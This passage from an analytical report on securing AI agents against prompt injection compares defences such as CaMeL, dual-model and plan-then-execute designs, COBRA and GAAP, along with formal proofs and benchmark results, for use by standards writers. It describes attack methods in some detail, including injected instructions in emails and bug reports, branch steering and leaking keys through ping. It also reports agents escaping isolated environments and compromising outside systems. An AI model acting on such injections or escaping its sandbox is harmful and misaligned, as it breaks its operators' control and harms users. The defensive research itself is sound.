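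How much the last column matters varies widely by product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose very little, because the choice and order of its actions should hardly ever depend on what a message contains. The invoice assistant mostly fits this description, but it would get stuck if the supplier wrote that the order now comes in two parts and the first needs a deposit, unless the plan already covered that case.

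Separated designs suit coding agents badly. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan made in advance cannot use what the agent learns while it runs, and software engineering consists largely of reading feedback and changing one's approach. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. A user asks for a summary of an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers keep track of their work. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and sensibly summarises both. The user is pleased, but the agent has changed its task because of something it read, which is also what happens in a prompt injection. The two cases differ in who wrote the text and how far the task changed, and software cannot easily establish either.

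A planner can get around part of the problem by writing branches in advance. Foerster and colleagues built agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen, so it writes a branch for every situation it expects, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for agents whose tools have well-defined functions. About half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run. This approach works because screens are fairly predictable. Writing branches in advance does not help with a request like "do what the supplier asks in this email", where the untrusted text contains the task itself. CaMeL's policies also have nothing to test when an agent clicks, because a click at a certain point may log in or delete a file, depending on what is there.

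Even when a task fits, outsiders keep some influence through data. A message can supply a false amount, or cause a reply to carry private information in invisible characters. It can also affect which of the planner's branches runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They used a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement to send the agent to another website. An agent with a memory may store something it read in one task and use it in a later one, a problem that *SPA* (2026) tries to solve by tracking stored data as well. An outsider can also target the human, for example through a summary that tells the employee to paste a long code into a website.

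### The inseparability theorem

All these designs put the separation outside the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* gives the main formal argument that the simpler alternative, training the model to keep instructions and data apart, cannot work perfectly. Its theorem concerns semantic-faithful control, which a model has if its decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. For example, if "pay account 123" does not trigger a payment, the same message in Base64 (a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits) must not trigger one either.

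The proof has three steps. It begins with the fact that a word has the same initial representation in the model whoever wrote it. Anything that tries to recover the source from representations alone, when half of them come from trusted text, must therefore make mistakes at a rate of at least

½ × (1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of trusted and untrusted text representations. It is 1 if the distributions never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5 percent of the time.

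Untrusted text has to feed into the same computation that produces the model's decisions, because a model that ignored the text could not do anything useful with it. Training covers a finite number of phrasings, but there are practically endless ways to encode a given meaning, so good behaviour on the trained phrasings does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Therefore, no method that works only inside the shared computation can guarantee the property.

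The theorem is weaker than it may sound. For the deeper layers of a model, where the decisions take shape, the overlap between trusted and untrusted text is an assumption, which the paper supports with measurements on a single model of 8 billion parameters. The last step proves that finite training cannot *certify* a model. It does not prove that every trained model has a flaw that somebody can exploit. The property is also not quite the same as resistance to injection: a model that obeyed every stranger, in every encoding, would satisfy it perfectly. (The paper presents it as a minimum requirement, so this is not a contradiction.)

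The theorem gives a standards committee good reason to reject any vendor's claim that training has made a model immune, but no reason to reject outcome rules. A model that fails once in 100,000 attempts is compatible with the theorem and would probably pass the sample outcome clause, which tolerated one unauthorised payment in 1,000 attempts.

The theorem exempts systems that enforce separation by construction. One exempt architecture processes instructions and data in separate encoders that meet only at a narrow interface. Others block untrusted text from reaching the computations that control decisions, or give each token a mark of origin that no user can forge. The most important exemption for current products covers systems in which software outside the model, such as CaMeL's interpreter, decides whether a tool may run.

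### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, from May 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with operating systems. An operating system treats the programs it runs as untrusted and checks each request to open a file or use the network, whether the program is malicious or merely broken. The paper proposes that agents treat their language model the same way. A reference monitor, software that allows or rejects each action according to a policy, should stand between the model and everything the model could damage.

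The protection then holds only if the policy expresses what the user and the company actually want, the monitor and the software under it work correctly, and every action passes through the monitor. Security engineers call the last condition complete mediation, and it is easy to get wrong.

Two agent systems had sensible restrictions that could be bypassed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable, run without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged, and looking up that address would send the keys to the attacker. In the other case, OpenAI ran agents in isolated environments for internal training and evaluation, with some of the models'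 safeguards off. A shared service for downloading software packages could still make requests to the internet on the agents' behalf. The agents used it to get out of their environments and then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, without an outsider directing them.

The formal policy may be the hardest part, because nobody yet knows how to verify that it matches a request in ordinary language. For example, "Do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which varies with the task. Tags are also hard to keep precise. When a model reads ten documents together, current methods have to treat its answer as depending on all ten and give it all their tags. After a few such steps, everything in the system carries every tag, and a policy can no longer use them to distinguish between values.

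This position paper claims that these mechanisms would prevent a large share of attacks, based on an analysis of eleven real attacks, without building a system and attacking it. Its three conditions are still a good checklist for evaluating any vendor's guarantee.

### Four verdicts on one pattern

Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a buyer can learn anything from a pattern's name. Dongol described 25 small agents in a formal language and used the proof checker Isabelle to establish which of them can leak secrets as a result of an injection.

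His criterion compares each agent with a hypothetical twin that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. An agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker distinguish only those secrets that the attacker could also have distinguished by writing to the twin. Agents can therefore pass even if they disclose information on purpose. For example, a calendar assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free will pass, because an attacker could get the same information from the twin by requesting a meeting.

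The planner with a quarantined reader received different verdicts depending on details that its name does not mention:

- Without tags on its values, the agent leaks. The reader can copy the user's private notes into an answer, which the plan then sends out.
- With tags and a monitor that refuses to send private values, it is secure however badly the reader behaves. However, it also refuses to send the honest reply.
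- With the same tags and a plan that sends "1" or "0" depending on the reader's answer, it leaks again. Neither digit carries a tag, but the choice between them can reveal something about the notes.
- The tagged agent that was secure also leaks if the attacker can see the requests that the monitor refused, for example in an error message.

All four would comply with a clause that required "a dual-LLM design".

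Dongol's analysis covers only leaks. It excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, so it does not show whether the invoice assistant would pay a thief. It also excludes agents without a fixed plan. These limits are serious for anyone who wants to certify a product, but they do not weaken the point about names.

Plan-then-execute has a similar problem. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends the pattern because it protects control flow, but the advanced forms the paper describes include loops in which the agent revises its plan. If the planner reads tool outputs before revising, untrusted text in those outputs can again influence the choice of actions. *SPA* finds the same weakness in designs that alternate between planning and acting. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise plan-then-execute without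 guaranteeing that control flow is protected.

Even CaMeL, the most careful of the three main designs, has flaws in how its interpreter tracks values. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one based on a classic puzzle in computer security. In simplified form, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false if a customer's bank balance is low. If `rich` is still true, the program sends an email to an outsider. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when a line that depends on a secret changes it. When the balance is high, no such line changes `rich`, so the interpreter treats it as public and allows the email, even though the email reveals that the balance is high.

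An outsider cannot directly request such a program, because the planner writes it from the user's request alone, so the flaw is more a gap in the guarantee than a ready-made attack. Later systems can still inherit flaws like this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reuses CaMeL's interpreter and acknowledges that it has the same flaw.

Garby and colleagues observe that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is sound. FIDES, a related system, has one, but only for a single fixed agent loop. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and proved that secret values cannot affect what an outside observer sees, except whether the program finishes. The labels can also mark values as untrusted, so a payment tool can reliably refuse an account number that came from a stranger. The proof covers every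 program in the language, a computer has checked it, and the interpreter it describes is the one that runs the agent. A developer can build a planner and a quarantined reader in this language, but does not have to, because the protection comes from the labels.

### What a rule should therefore name

Dongol gives examples of agents that have the named design but lack the security property, and Garby and colleagues show that an agent can have the property without the design. Both findings favour structural rules over design rules. The sample structural clause forbids letting outside content determine which account receives a payment. It would exclude a plan-then-execute assistant that takes the account number from the mail, but accept one that uses the supplier register.

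A good design rule can come close to this. The sample design clause for the invoice assistant let the reader return only an invoice number, an amount and a due date, so the account number could not come from a message. A clause that detailed has the property built in, but it suits only one product. A committee writing for all agents will be tempted to shorten it to the name of a pattern, which would leave out the details that provide the protection.

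Dongol gives the best formal argument for a general design rule. He proved that if an agent permanently loses every tool an injection could call as soon as it first reads untrusted content, it does not leak through injections, whatever its plan. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The rule can be stated in one sentence, and an auditor could check it without much training. An agent that only summarises mail could follow it without losing any function. The invoice assistant, however, could never pay anything after opening a message, unless the developer used a variant that returns the tools when the model starts a fresh session with no memory of the mail.

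Formal analysis also helps find flaws in structural rules. A monitor that refuses every request satisfies Dongol's criterion, so a structural rule needs the same kind of task-completion requirement as the sample outcome clause. A rule that requires human approval should also specify exactly what the approval covers. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves sending a reply, and an injected instruction uses up that approval to send private data before the real reply goes out. Limiting the approval to the exact text prevents this, though the attacker may still learn something from the timing. Approving "a payment" presumably creates the same problem, so an employee should approve a particular amount to a particular account.

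The property also has to hold in the software the vendor ships. A diagram of CaMeL would have satisfied an auditor who asked for provenance tracking, but the flaw with the variable `rich` was in the interpreter's code. Few vendors will have a machine-checked proof in the near future. When a vendor has none, an auditor who traces the paths to the payment tool also needs to know which component enforces the property and what that component assumes.

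## What experiments and products show about separated designs

Proofs don't show how much useful work a separated agent can still do, so experimenters measure task success alongside the attack success rate. Many of them use AgentDojo, a set of simulated services (an office suite, a bank, a travel agency and a workplace chat) in which an agent carries out tasks with tools. *AgentDojo* (2024) started with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's. For example, the user asks the agent to send the team leader a summary of unread mail, while a hidden instruction tells it to send the calendar to an outside server. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the hidden text is placed where an outsider's text would naturally appear, and ordinary code checks afterwards whether, for example, money has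 moved. AgentDojo's creators called their first attacks "relatively simple", so a good score on the benchmark is only a minimum requirement.

### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

In July 2026, *Twin Agent* reported a comparison on AgentDojo using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The undefended agent completed 61.9 percent of its tasks, and 41.5 percent of the injections worked. With CaMeL, which plans first and then checks where each value came from, no injection worked, but task success fell to 30.9 percent. The researchers were promoting a rival design and, to save computing, allowed CaMeL's planner three attempts instead of ten. They put the success rate in CaMeL's own paper at about 35 percent. Even at that rate, the agent would complete over two fifths fewer tasks than it did undefended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected an email assistant to lose very little utility, though AgentDojo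 covers much more than email.

A newer model does not necessarily close the gap. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL did much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5, so they used GPT-5 to show CaMeL at its best. This is a problem for a standard that requires a particular design and is meant to last through several generations of models.

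CaMeL did worse still on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, code hosting and daily life. Agents in these tasks have to react to what they find, including text with instructions they should follow. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that nearly all the defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggled. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the models and no attack on it succeeded, but an agent that does nothing would also resist every attack.

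The zero may be partly due to missing preparation, since CaMeL needs policies for each set of tools. The *AutoDojo* team left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because of the work involved. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of tests on another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, because the benchmark's simple interface could not accommodate CaMeL's interpreter and policies without replacing the core of the defence. Stanley and colleagues instead believe that CaMeL's design cannot handle tasks that go beyond the user's first request. Under either explanation, a company required to adopt CaMeL would have to do a lot of engineering for its own tools, and its assistant might still fail to finish tasks.

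Their own system, GAAP, gives the agent more freedom by letting it plan in several rounds. GAAP tracks which private data has flowed into each round. When data is about to go to a new recipient, GAAP prompts the user for approval and stores the answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent and did 10 percent worse on AgentDyn, assuming that the user approved every disclosure. None of the seven fixed attacks, each tried on 20 tasks, extracted private data.

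This flexibility increased the average task time from 28 seconds to 188 and nearly tripled the cost of using the model. GAAP guarantees only that private data stays private, so it would not stop the invoice assistant from paying a thief if the payment disclosed only data that the user had agreed to share.

### An email assistant split in two

The simplest separated design gives one agent the mail and another the tools. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested it in March 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They took their attacks from a public Microsoft challenge, in which people had tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Out of 22,899 distinct attacks, 649 (2.83 percent) worked on a single agent running the model gpt-5-mini. Cheng and Tsao then ran those 649 against three defences:

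- Structured messages alone: one agent had to put each email into a summary with fixed fields before acting. 92 attacks succeeded, or 14.18 percent.
- Isolation alone: a reader without the email tool wrote a summary, and a second agent with the tool received only the summary. Two attacks succeeded, or 0.31 percent.
- Both together: no attack succeeded.

The comparison between the defences suggests that taking the tool away from the reader matters far more than tidying the message. The drop from 100 percent is harder to interpret. Every attack succeeded against the single agent only because Cheng and Tsao had selected the ones that beat it. Since a language model can respond differently to the same input, some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second try even with no defence.

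The zero result also depends on the attacks used. People wrote these emails to fool the challenge's own assistant, and nobody revised them to produce a summary that would persuade a second agent. In the full design, 63.7 percent of the summaries still contained some of the injected content. The second agent did not act on it, but the design did not rule that out, because one of the fixed fields holds free text.

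Cheng and Tsao did not report task success. The assistant in the challenge only had to summarise mail or answer questions about it, so one that never sent a message could have scored just as well on security. Cheng and Tsao nevertheless recommend this architecture as a "baseline security requirement" for agents that handle untrusted input. Their results support taking dangerous tools away from the agent that reads the mail, but they do not show how much this would limit an assistant whose job includes sending replies or paying invoices.

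### Coding agents

Coding agents are a harder case because they often have to understand untrusted text to do their task, as when they fix a bug that a stranger reported. *Twin Agent* tested coding agents on 232 real bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, with instructions added to the bug reports to delete a file or write a secret code into one. An undefended agent running GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2 percent of the bugs and followed 97 percent of the injected instructions. Separating the part that read the reports from the part that edited the code, with no messages between them, stopped every injection. The agent also fixed no bugs, because the editing part had no information about what was wrong with the code.

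One compromise design lets a little text pass between two agents. The explorer reads the bug report, watches the other agent work, and may send it hints of up to 100 characters, such as where to look next. A detector screens each hint for injections. The system fixed 62.5 percent of the bugs, and none of the static attacks worked. On AgentDojo, the same design with hints of up to 200 characters completed 62.9 percent of tasks, with an attack success rate of 0.1 percent. Its task success was roughly double CaMeL's, with almost the same measured security.

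This security, however, relies on the observation that current models seldom fall for short injections, which could change with a later model or a cleverer attacker. To test it with an adaptive attack, the researchers used a language model to refine malicious hints over 100 rounds, then planted an instruction in the bug report telling the explorer to copy such a hint word for word. In a separate test, the explorer copied the hints every time. The editor carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 full runs, or 4.7 percent.

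When the researchers repeated those 11 runs five times each, the attack never worked again, so its earlier success was mostly luck. But anyone can try again by filing another bug report, which makes this result less reassuring.

### Agents that operate a computer

For agents that look at a screen and click, the performance lost under a separated design depends heavily on how many attempts they get. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this work and retained up to 57 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure comes from 109 tasks that the undefended model had solved, of which the separated version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. A user who relies on repeated attempts also has to identify which one succeeded.

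In October 2026, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues measured how well this design protected against branch steering, in which an attacker feeds the agent false data so that it takes a harmful branch of its own plan. For *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, they built 101 tasks, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to a patient's medication. On the cases that an ordinary agent could attempt, attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against the ordinary agent and 89.5 percent against the separated one. The same separated design had blocked all 51 conventional injections on a different benchmark, OS-Harm. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the OS-Harm result while its customers remained vulnerable to branch steering.

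Their revised design, COBRA, decides in advance which websites, operations and values each branch may use. Software then checks every outgoing web request and tool call against those limits. None of 199 attacks got through, and COBRA wrongly blocked 4 of 138 legitimate runs. (The benchmark counts an attack as successful when a harmful action violates the limits in force at that point. The zero therefore shows that COBRA enforced its limits, but much less about whether the limits were right.)

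COBRA also relies on the websites it visits for an approved description of what each request does, which it needs to tell harmless operations from harmful ones. On one outside benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused the site the agent was meant to use succeeded without such a description, and none did with it. Site owners may not want to publish these descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues tried to generate them automatically, and the results covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks.

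COBRA's effect on task success depended on the model. Across 361 tasks with five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 184 without a defense and 140 inside COBRA, about a quarter fewer. UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 85 by itself and 133 inside COBRA, where GPT-5 did the planning. The gain for UI-TARS mostly shows the value of a better planner. A company that already uses a strong model should expect something closer to the drop for Claude Sonnet 5.

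### Apps that attack each other

An agent may also install apps from strangers. IsolateGPT, an earlier design, runs each app in its own compartment so that a malicious one cannot reach the others. *ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, reports three ways around this isolation. In its example, a user compares taxi fares with an honest app, MetroHail, and a malicious one, QuickRide.

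QuickRide could make the agent give up before consulting MetroHail by returning a warning that criminals were using every fare calculator to distribute drugs. It could also return an instruction to report an inflated fare for MetroHail, or put an instruction in its own description telling the planner to leave MetroHail out. The compartments worked, so the system would have passed a check for "isolation", but a central language model still read their output and decided what to do next.

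ACE writes its plan from the user's request alone, before checking which apps are installed, and then matches each step to an app. All three attacks failed against it, as did every injection in 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and 2,000 trials on a second benchmark. Both benchmarks use fixed lists of attacks. A designated attacker app did run three times, but only because it suited the user's task. On InjecAgent, ACE used the right app in about 84 percent of cases with GPT-4o and about 60 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither benchmark checks the answer, so these figures measure only whether the right app ran. On a third benchmark, which does check answers, ACE with GPT-4.1 got between 80 and 95 percent right, depending on the type of task.

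### Checking the action before it runs

Some designs place their protections mainly between the agent's decision and the computer that carries it out. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built one with a planner, a gate that approves or refuses each action, an executor and an auditor. His tests begin with a dangerous action the agent has already proposed, so his percentages cannot be compared directly with results from injection tests.

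With no controls, 98.3 percent of attempts to get a forbidden action past the system succeeded. The full four-role design lowered this to 30.8 percent, and adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts what any program can write or delete, lowered it to 7.7 percent. Comparing only the first and last figures would therefore overstate the effect of separating roles, because the sandbox produced the second drop. The final system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate operations (11.1 percent). The attack list was again fixed in advance, and one person did all the work on one Windows machine.

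Jing's most useful finding for standards may be that he discovered four defects in his own system by running attacks and none by reviewing the design. In one, the executor checked that somebody had approved the request but not that the file was unchanged, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved, swap it and have the new one run. In another, an approval could be used more than once. An auditor who read the architecture documents would have seen a gate, an executor and an approval step in the right order. This weakens one of the main arguments for design rules, that an inspector can check them without running attacks.

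### How long each design lasted

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets the reader return only kinds of data that cannot resemble free text. It reports an attack success rate of zero with "non-trivial utility". *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, November 2026) proposes allowing an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to take that action. If Ben's report supplies a value that Ava's agent writes into a customer's record, both Ben and Ava need permission to edit the record. Applied strictly to the invoice assistant, this rule would block payment of genuine invoices as well as forged ones, because suppliers do not normally have permission to make payments from their customers' accounts.

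| Date | Design | Weakness or limit, and when researchers reported it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Planner and quarantined reader | A message can supply the wrong recipient (2025) |
| 2025 | IsolateGPT | Three attacks by Li and colleagues (February 2026) |
| March 2025 | CaMeL | No tasks completed on AgentDyn (February 2026); a gap in how its interpreter tracks values (2026) |
| September 2025 | Type-directed separation | Designs that restrict messages this way often lose many tasks, according to *Twin Agent* (July 2026) |
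| January 2026 | CaMeL for computer use | Branch steering (same paper); 89.5 percent attack success (October 2026) |
| February 2026 | ACE | Handles single requests only (same paper) |
| April 2026 | GAAP | Protects private data but not the choice of action (same paper) |
| July 2026 | Twin Agent | 4.7 percent success for an adaptive attack (same paper) |
| October 2026 | COBRA | Misuse of a permitted site when no site description exists (same paper) |
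| November 2026 | Conflux | No claim about task success (same paper) |

If a committee had written IsolateGPT into a standard in 2025, by February 2026 that standard would have required a design with three published attacks against it. The newer designs in the table may look more secure only because fewer people have had time to attack them. Among the papers on the 2026 designs, only *Twin Agent* and Foerster and colleagues report attacks optimised against the specific defence. Zingrillo and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew how COBRA worked but could not see or adapt to its plan. Tests of GAAP and ACE used fixed lists of attacks or hand-made examples.

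The designs are also not converging on one method. CaMeL, ACE and COBRA fix a plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. GAAP and Twin Agent let the agent change its plan as it learns more, and Conflux allows any influence but checks permission afterwards. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt list eleven defences outside the model besides CaMeL and the original two-model pattern. A rule requiring plan-then-execute would have excluded several of the year's more promising ideas.

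The designs differ less in what makes the final decision about an action. In CaMeL, ACE, GAAP, COBRA and Conflux, ordinary software decides whether an action may run, using rules that the reading model cannot change. Twin Agent is the exception, since a language model that has read the hints chooses the command. Most of these revisions would have complied with a structural rule that required ordinary software to make the final decision.

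### What commercial agents use

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes what companies were doing in June 2026. Its references connect many of the measures to particular firms:

| Company | Measures |
|---|---|
| Google | Training with reinforcement learning; classifiers that flag attacks |
| OpenAI | An order of priority among instructions from different sources; a check that stops agents from automatically opening web addresses not already publicly indexed |
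| Anthropic | Permission for each tool, which users can grant for a single occasion; a directory of vetted tools |
| Microsoft | Prompt Shields, a detector for injected instructions |
| Meta | A classifier; advice not to let one agent combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication |

The brief also recommends sandboxes and human confirmation for irreversible actions, and mentions a mode in which an agent browses without the user's login details. It describes CaMeL approvingly as a design pattern with deterministic guarantees, but names no product that uses CaMeL or any other separated design. This is only weak evidence that no such product exists, since a company may use a separated design without publishing it, but an industry group that knew of a commercial example would probably have named it.

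The Frontier Model Forum argues for relying on detectors as well as fixed limits because fixed limits alone may not strike the desired balance between security and usefulness. The losses in usefulness measured with CaMeL make that believable, though the conclusion is also convenient for companies whose products already use both.

Zingrillo and colleagues likewise report that most agents that operate a computer run a loop in which a single model looks at the screen, reasons and picks the next action. The Claude Code flaw described earlier, in which a hidden instruction could make the agent send out secret keys through the `ping` command, arose in a similar design. One model read the untrusted file and chose the command. The protection was a human's approval, but commands on a list of supposedly safe ones, including `ping`, did not need it. A rule that checked where the data in an outgoing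 command came from could have blocked the leak whatever the command was.

Little of the research on separation has reached products. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of the security of language models offered as services, including 50 defences. The proportion of defences that researchers had tested on production services was less than half the proportion for attacks. The survey covers much more than agents, but the pattern matches the experiments above. Nearly all of them used research prototypes on simulated tasks, and nobody has published results from long-term use of CaMeL in a real workplace.

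### What a strict mandate would forbid

The effects of a design mandate depend on its wording. A rule that every agent must finalize its plan before reading untrusted content would forbid the usual kind of computer-use agent and ordinary coding agents. The available replacements would finish less work. Claude Sonnet 5 would complete about a quarter fewer tasks inside COBRA, and CaMeL might complete none on tasks like those in AgentDyn. The rule would also forbid Twin Agent, which fixed as many bugs as the undefended agent.

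A rule that the model reading untrusted content must have no dangerous tools would allow Twin Agent and the two-part OpenClaw assistant and forbid the single-model loop. But it would also allow the separated computer-use agent, against which 89.5 percent of branch-steering attacks succeeded, so customers would pay for the redesign and still be exposed.

The structural version, that untrusted content must not be able to choose a privileged action, looks the strictest, but how much it forbids depends on what counts as privileged. Read literally, it excludes Twin Agent, because a hint from a stranger's bug report can influence which command the editor runs. A coding agent confined to a sandbox, with no passwords, internet connection or power to publish its changes, can do very little harm even if an attacker controls it completely, so it could keep its single-model loop and still comply, provided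 that the sandbox held and someone reviewed the code before using it.

The same agent could not comply if it had internet access and the company's keys, and neither could an email assistant that reads mail from strangers and can send anything to anyone. Their vendors would have to remove permissions or add checks on recipients and values, and some customers would lose features they use every day. For the invoice assistant, the obvious check is a register of approved accounts. There is no equivalent for an agent whose users ask it to "deal with whatever is in my inbox", and experiments so far have not produced a design that keeps most of such an agent's usefulness and also guarantees the property.

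## Whether resistance to injected instructions can be tested

An outcome rule needs a test that secure agents pass and insecure ones fail. The pass mark usually proposed is a maximum attack success rate. The sample outcome clause for the invoice assistant, for example, allowed one unauthorised payment in 1,000 attempts, or 0.1 percent. But the rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent, so honest testers can get very different numbers for the same product.

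### Choices behind the percentage

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid this from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, whether or not it hid this. The higher rate is the relevant one for an agent that pays invoices, because the company loses money on a fraudulent payment even if the agent discloses it.

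The success rate also depends on the denominator. Contestants could try an attack, look at the response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5 percent of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For its browser agent, Anthropic has reported successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered.

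Testers also choose the attacker's goals and how many times to try each attack. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both choices in January 2025 with an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the attacker had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but some goals succeeded far more often than others, and the average counted a harmless email the same as a ransom demand. When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average rose to 80 percent.

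Test results can depend even more on the kind of work the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment in early 2026. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8 percent for a single attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th.

Testers also decide what the attacker knows. The Gray Swan contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A thief writing to a stranger's assistant would have neither piece of information, but may know which defence the product uses, especially if a standard requires it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked a defence called MELON, which runs the agent a second time on a different task and checks for suspicious repeated actions. An automated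 attacker succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about MELON and 95 percent of the time with information about how it worked.

A pass mark of "below 1 percent" therefore means little unless the clause also specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker is trying to do, how many attempts are allowed and what counts as success. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December 2026, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A shared vocabulary like this would let a committee at least specify an attacker in a paragraph.

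### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

Some testers replay a fixed list of known attacks, while others use adaptive attacks, which they revise to get past the specific defence under test. The two methods can give very different results, so a reader can't interpret a vendor's score without knowing which one the vendor used.

At the time of CAISI's experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo, the strongest of which succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and workplace chat, although they were not designed for those settings.

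Nasr and colleagues similarly tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks in October 2025. Some defences targeted prompt injection and others targeted jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. For example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against a model trained to resist injections, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time. The most resistant of four separate detectors still let 71 percent of attacks through.

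These attackers had large computing budgets, and against the detectors they could see a confidence score that a real product would normally hide, so their success rates are probably higher than an ordinary criminal's would be. The twelve defences relied on warnings in the prompt, training, detectors or checks that the attacker was not supposed to know about. None was a separated design such as CaMeL, in which ordinary software decides whether an action may run. The results are therefore evidence against trusting fixed tests, and against trusting those kinds of defence alone, but they are not direct evidence about separated designs.

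In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues also bypassed all eight agent defences they tried, with success rates above 50 percent.

Good adaptive tests used to require rare skills, which made them expensive and hard to repeat. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while participants in their human contest collectively succeeded every time. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes a cheaper method, in which an ordinary AI coding assistant reads a defence's code and writes attacks to suit it. This method raised attack success rates against three recent defences by up to 50 to 60 percent.

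### Results from 2026

By autumn 2026, attacks written by people were almost too weak to test the best models. Fewer than 1 percent of attacks from the Gray Swan contests succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. The Google DeepMind team built an automated attacker from 16 cooperating agents. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

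The researchers gave the attacker harmless goals, such as getting the agent to record a blood pressure reading while it was booking a tutor. A model that refuses to steal because it recognises theft may still follow other injected instructions, and testing with harmless goals reveals this. This matters for the invoice assistant because its normal job is to make payments, so a payment to the wrong account does not look like a crime.

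Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320, when the attacking agents also ran Gemini 4 Argon. Attacks succeeded in 99 scenarios against each of three models with downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). The researchers had switched off the defences that Google puts around its models, so these figures describe the models and not the finished products.

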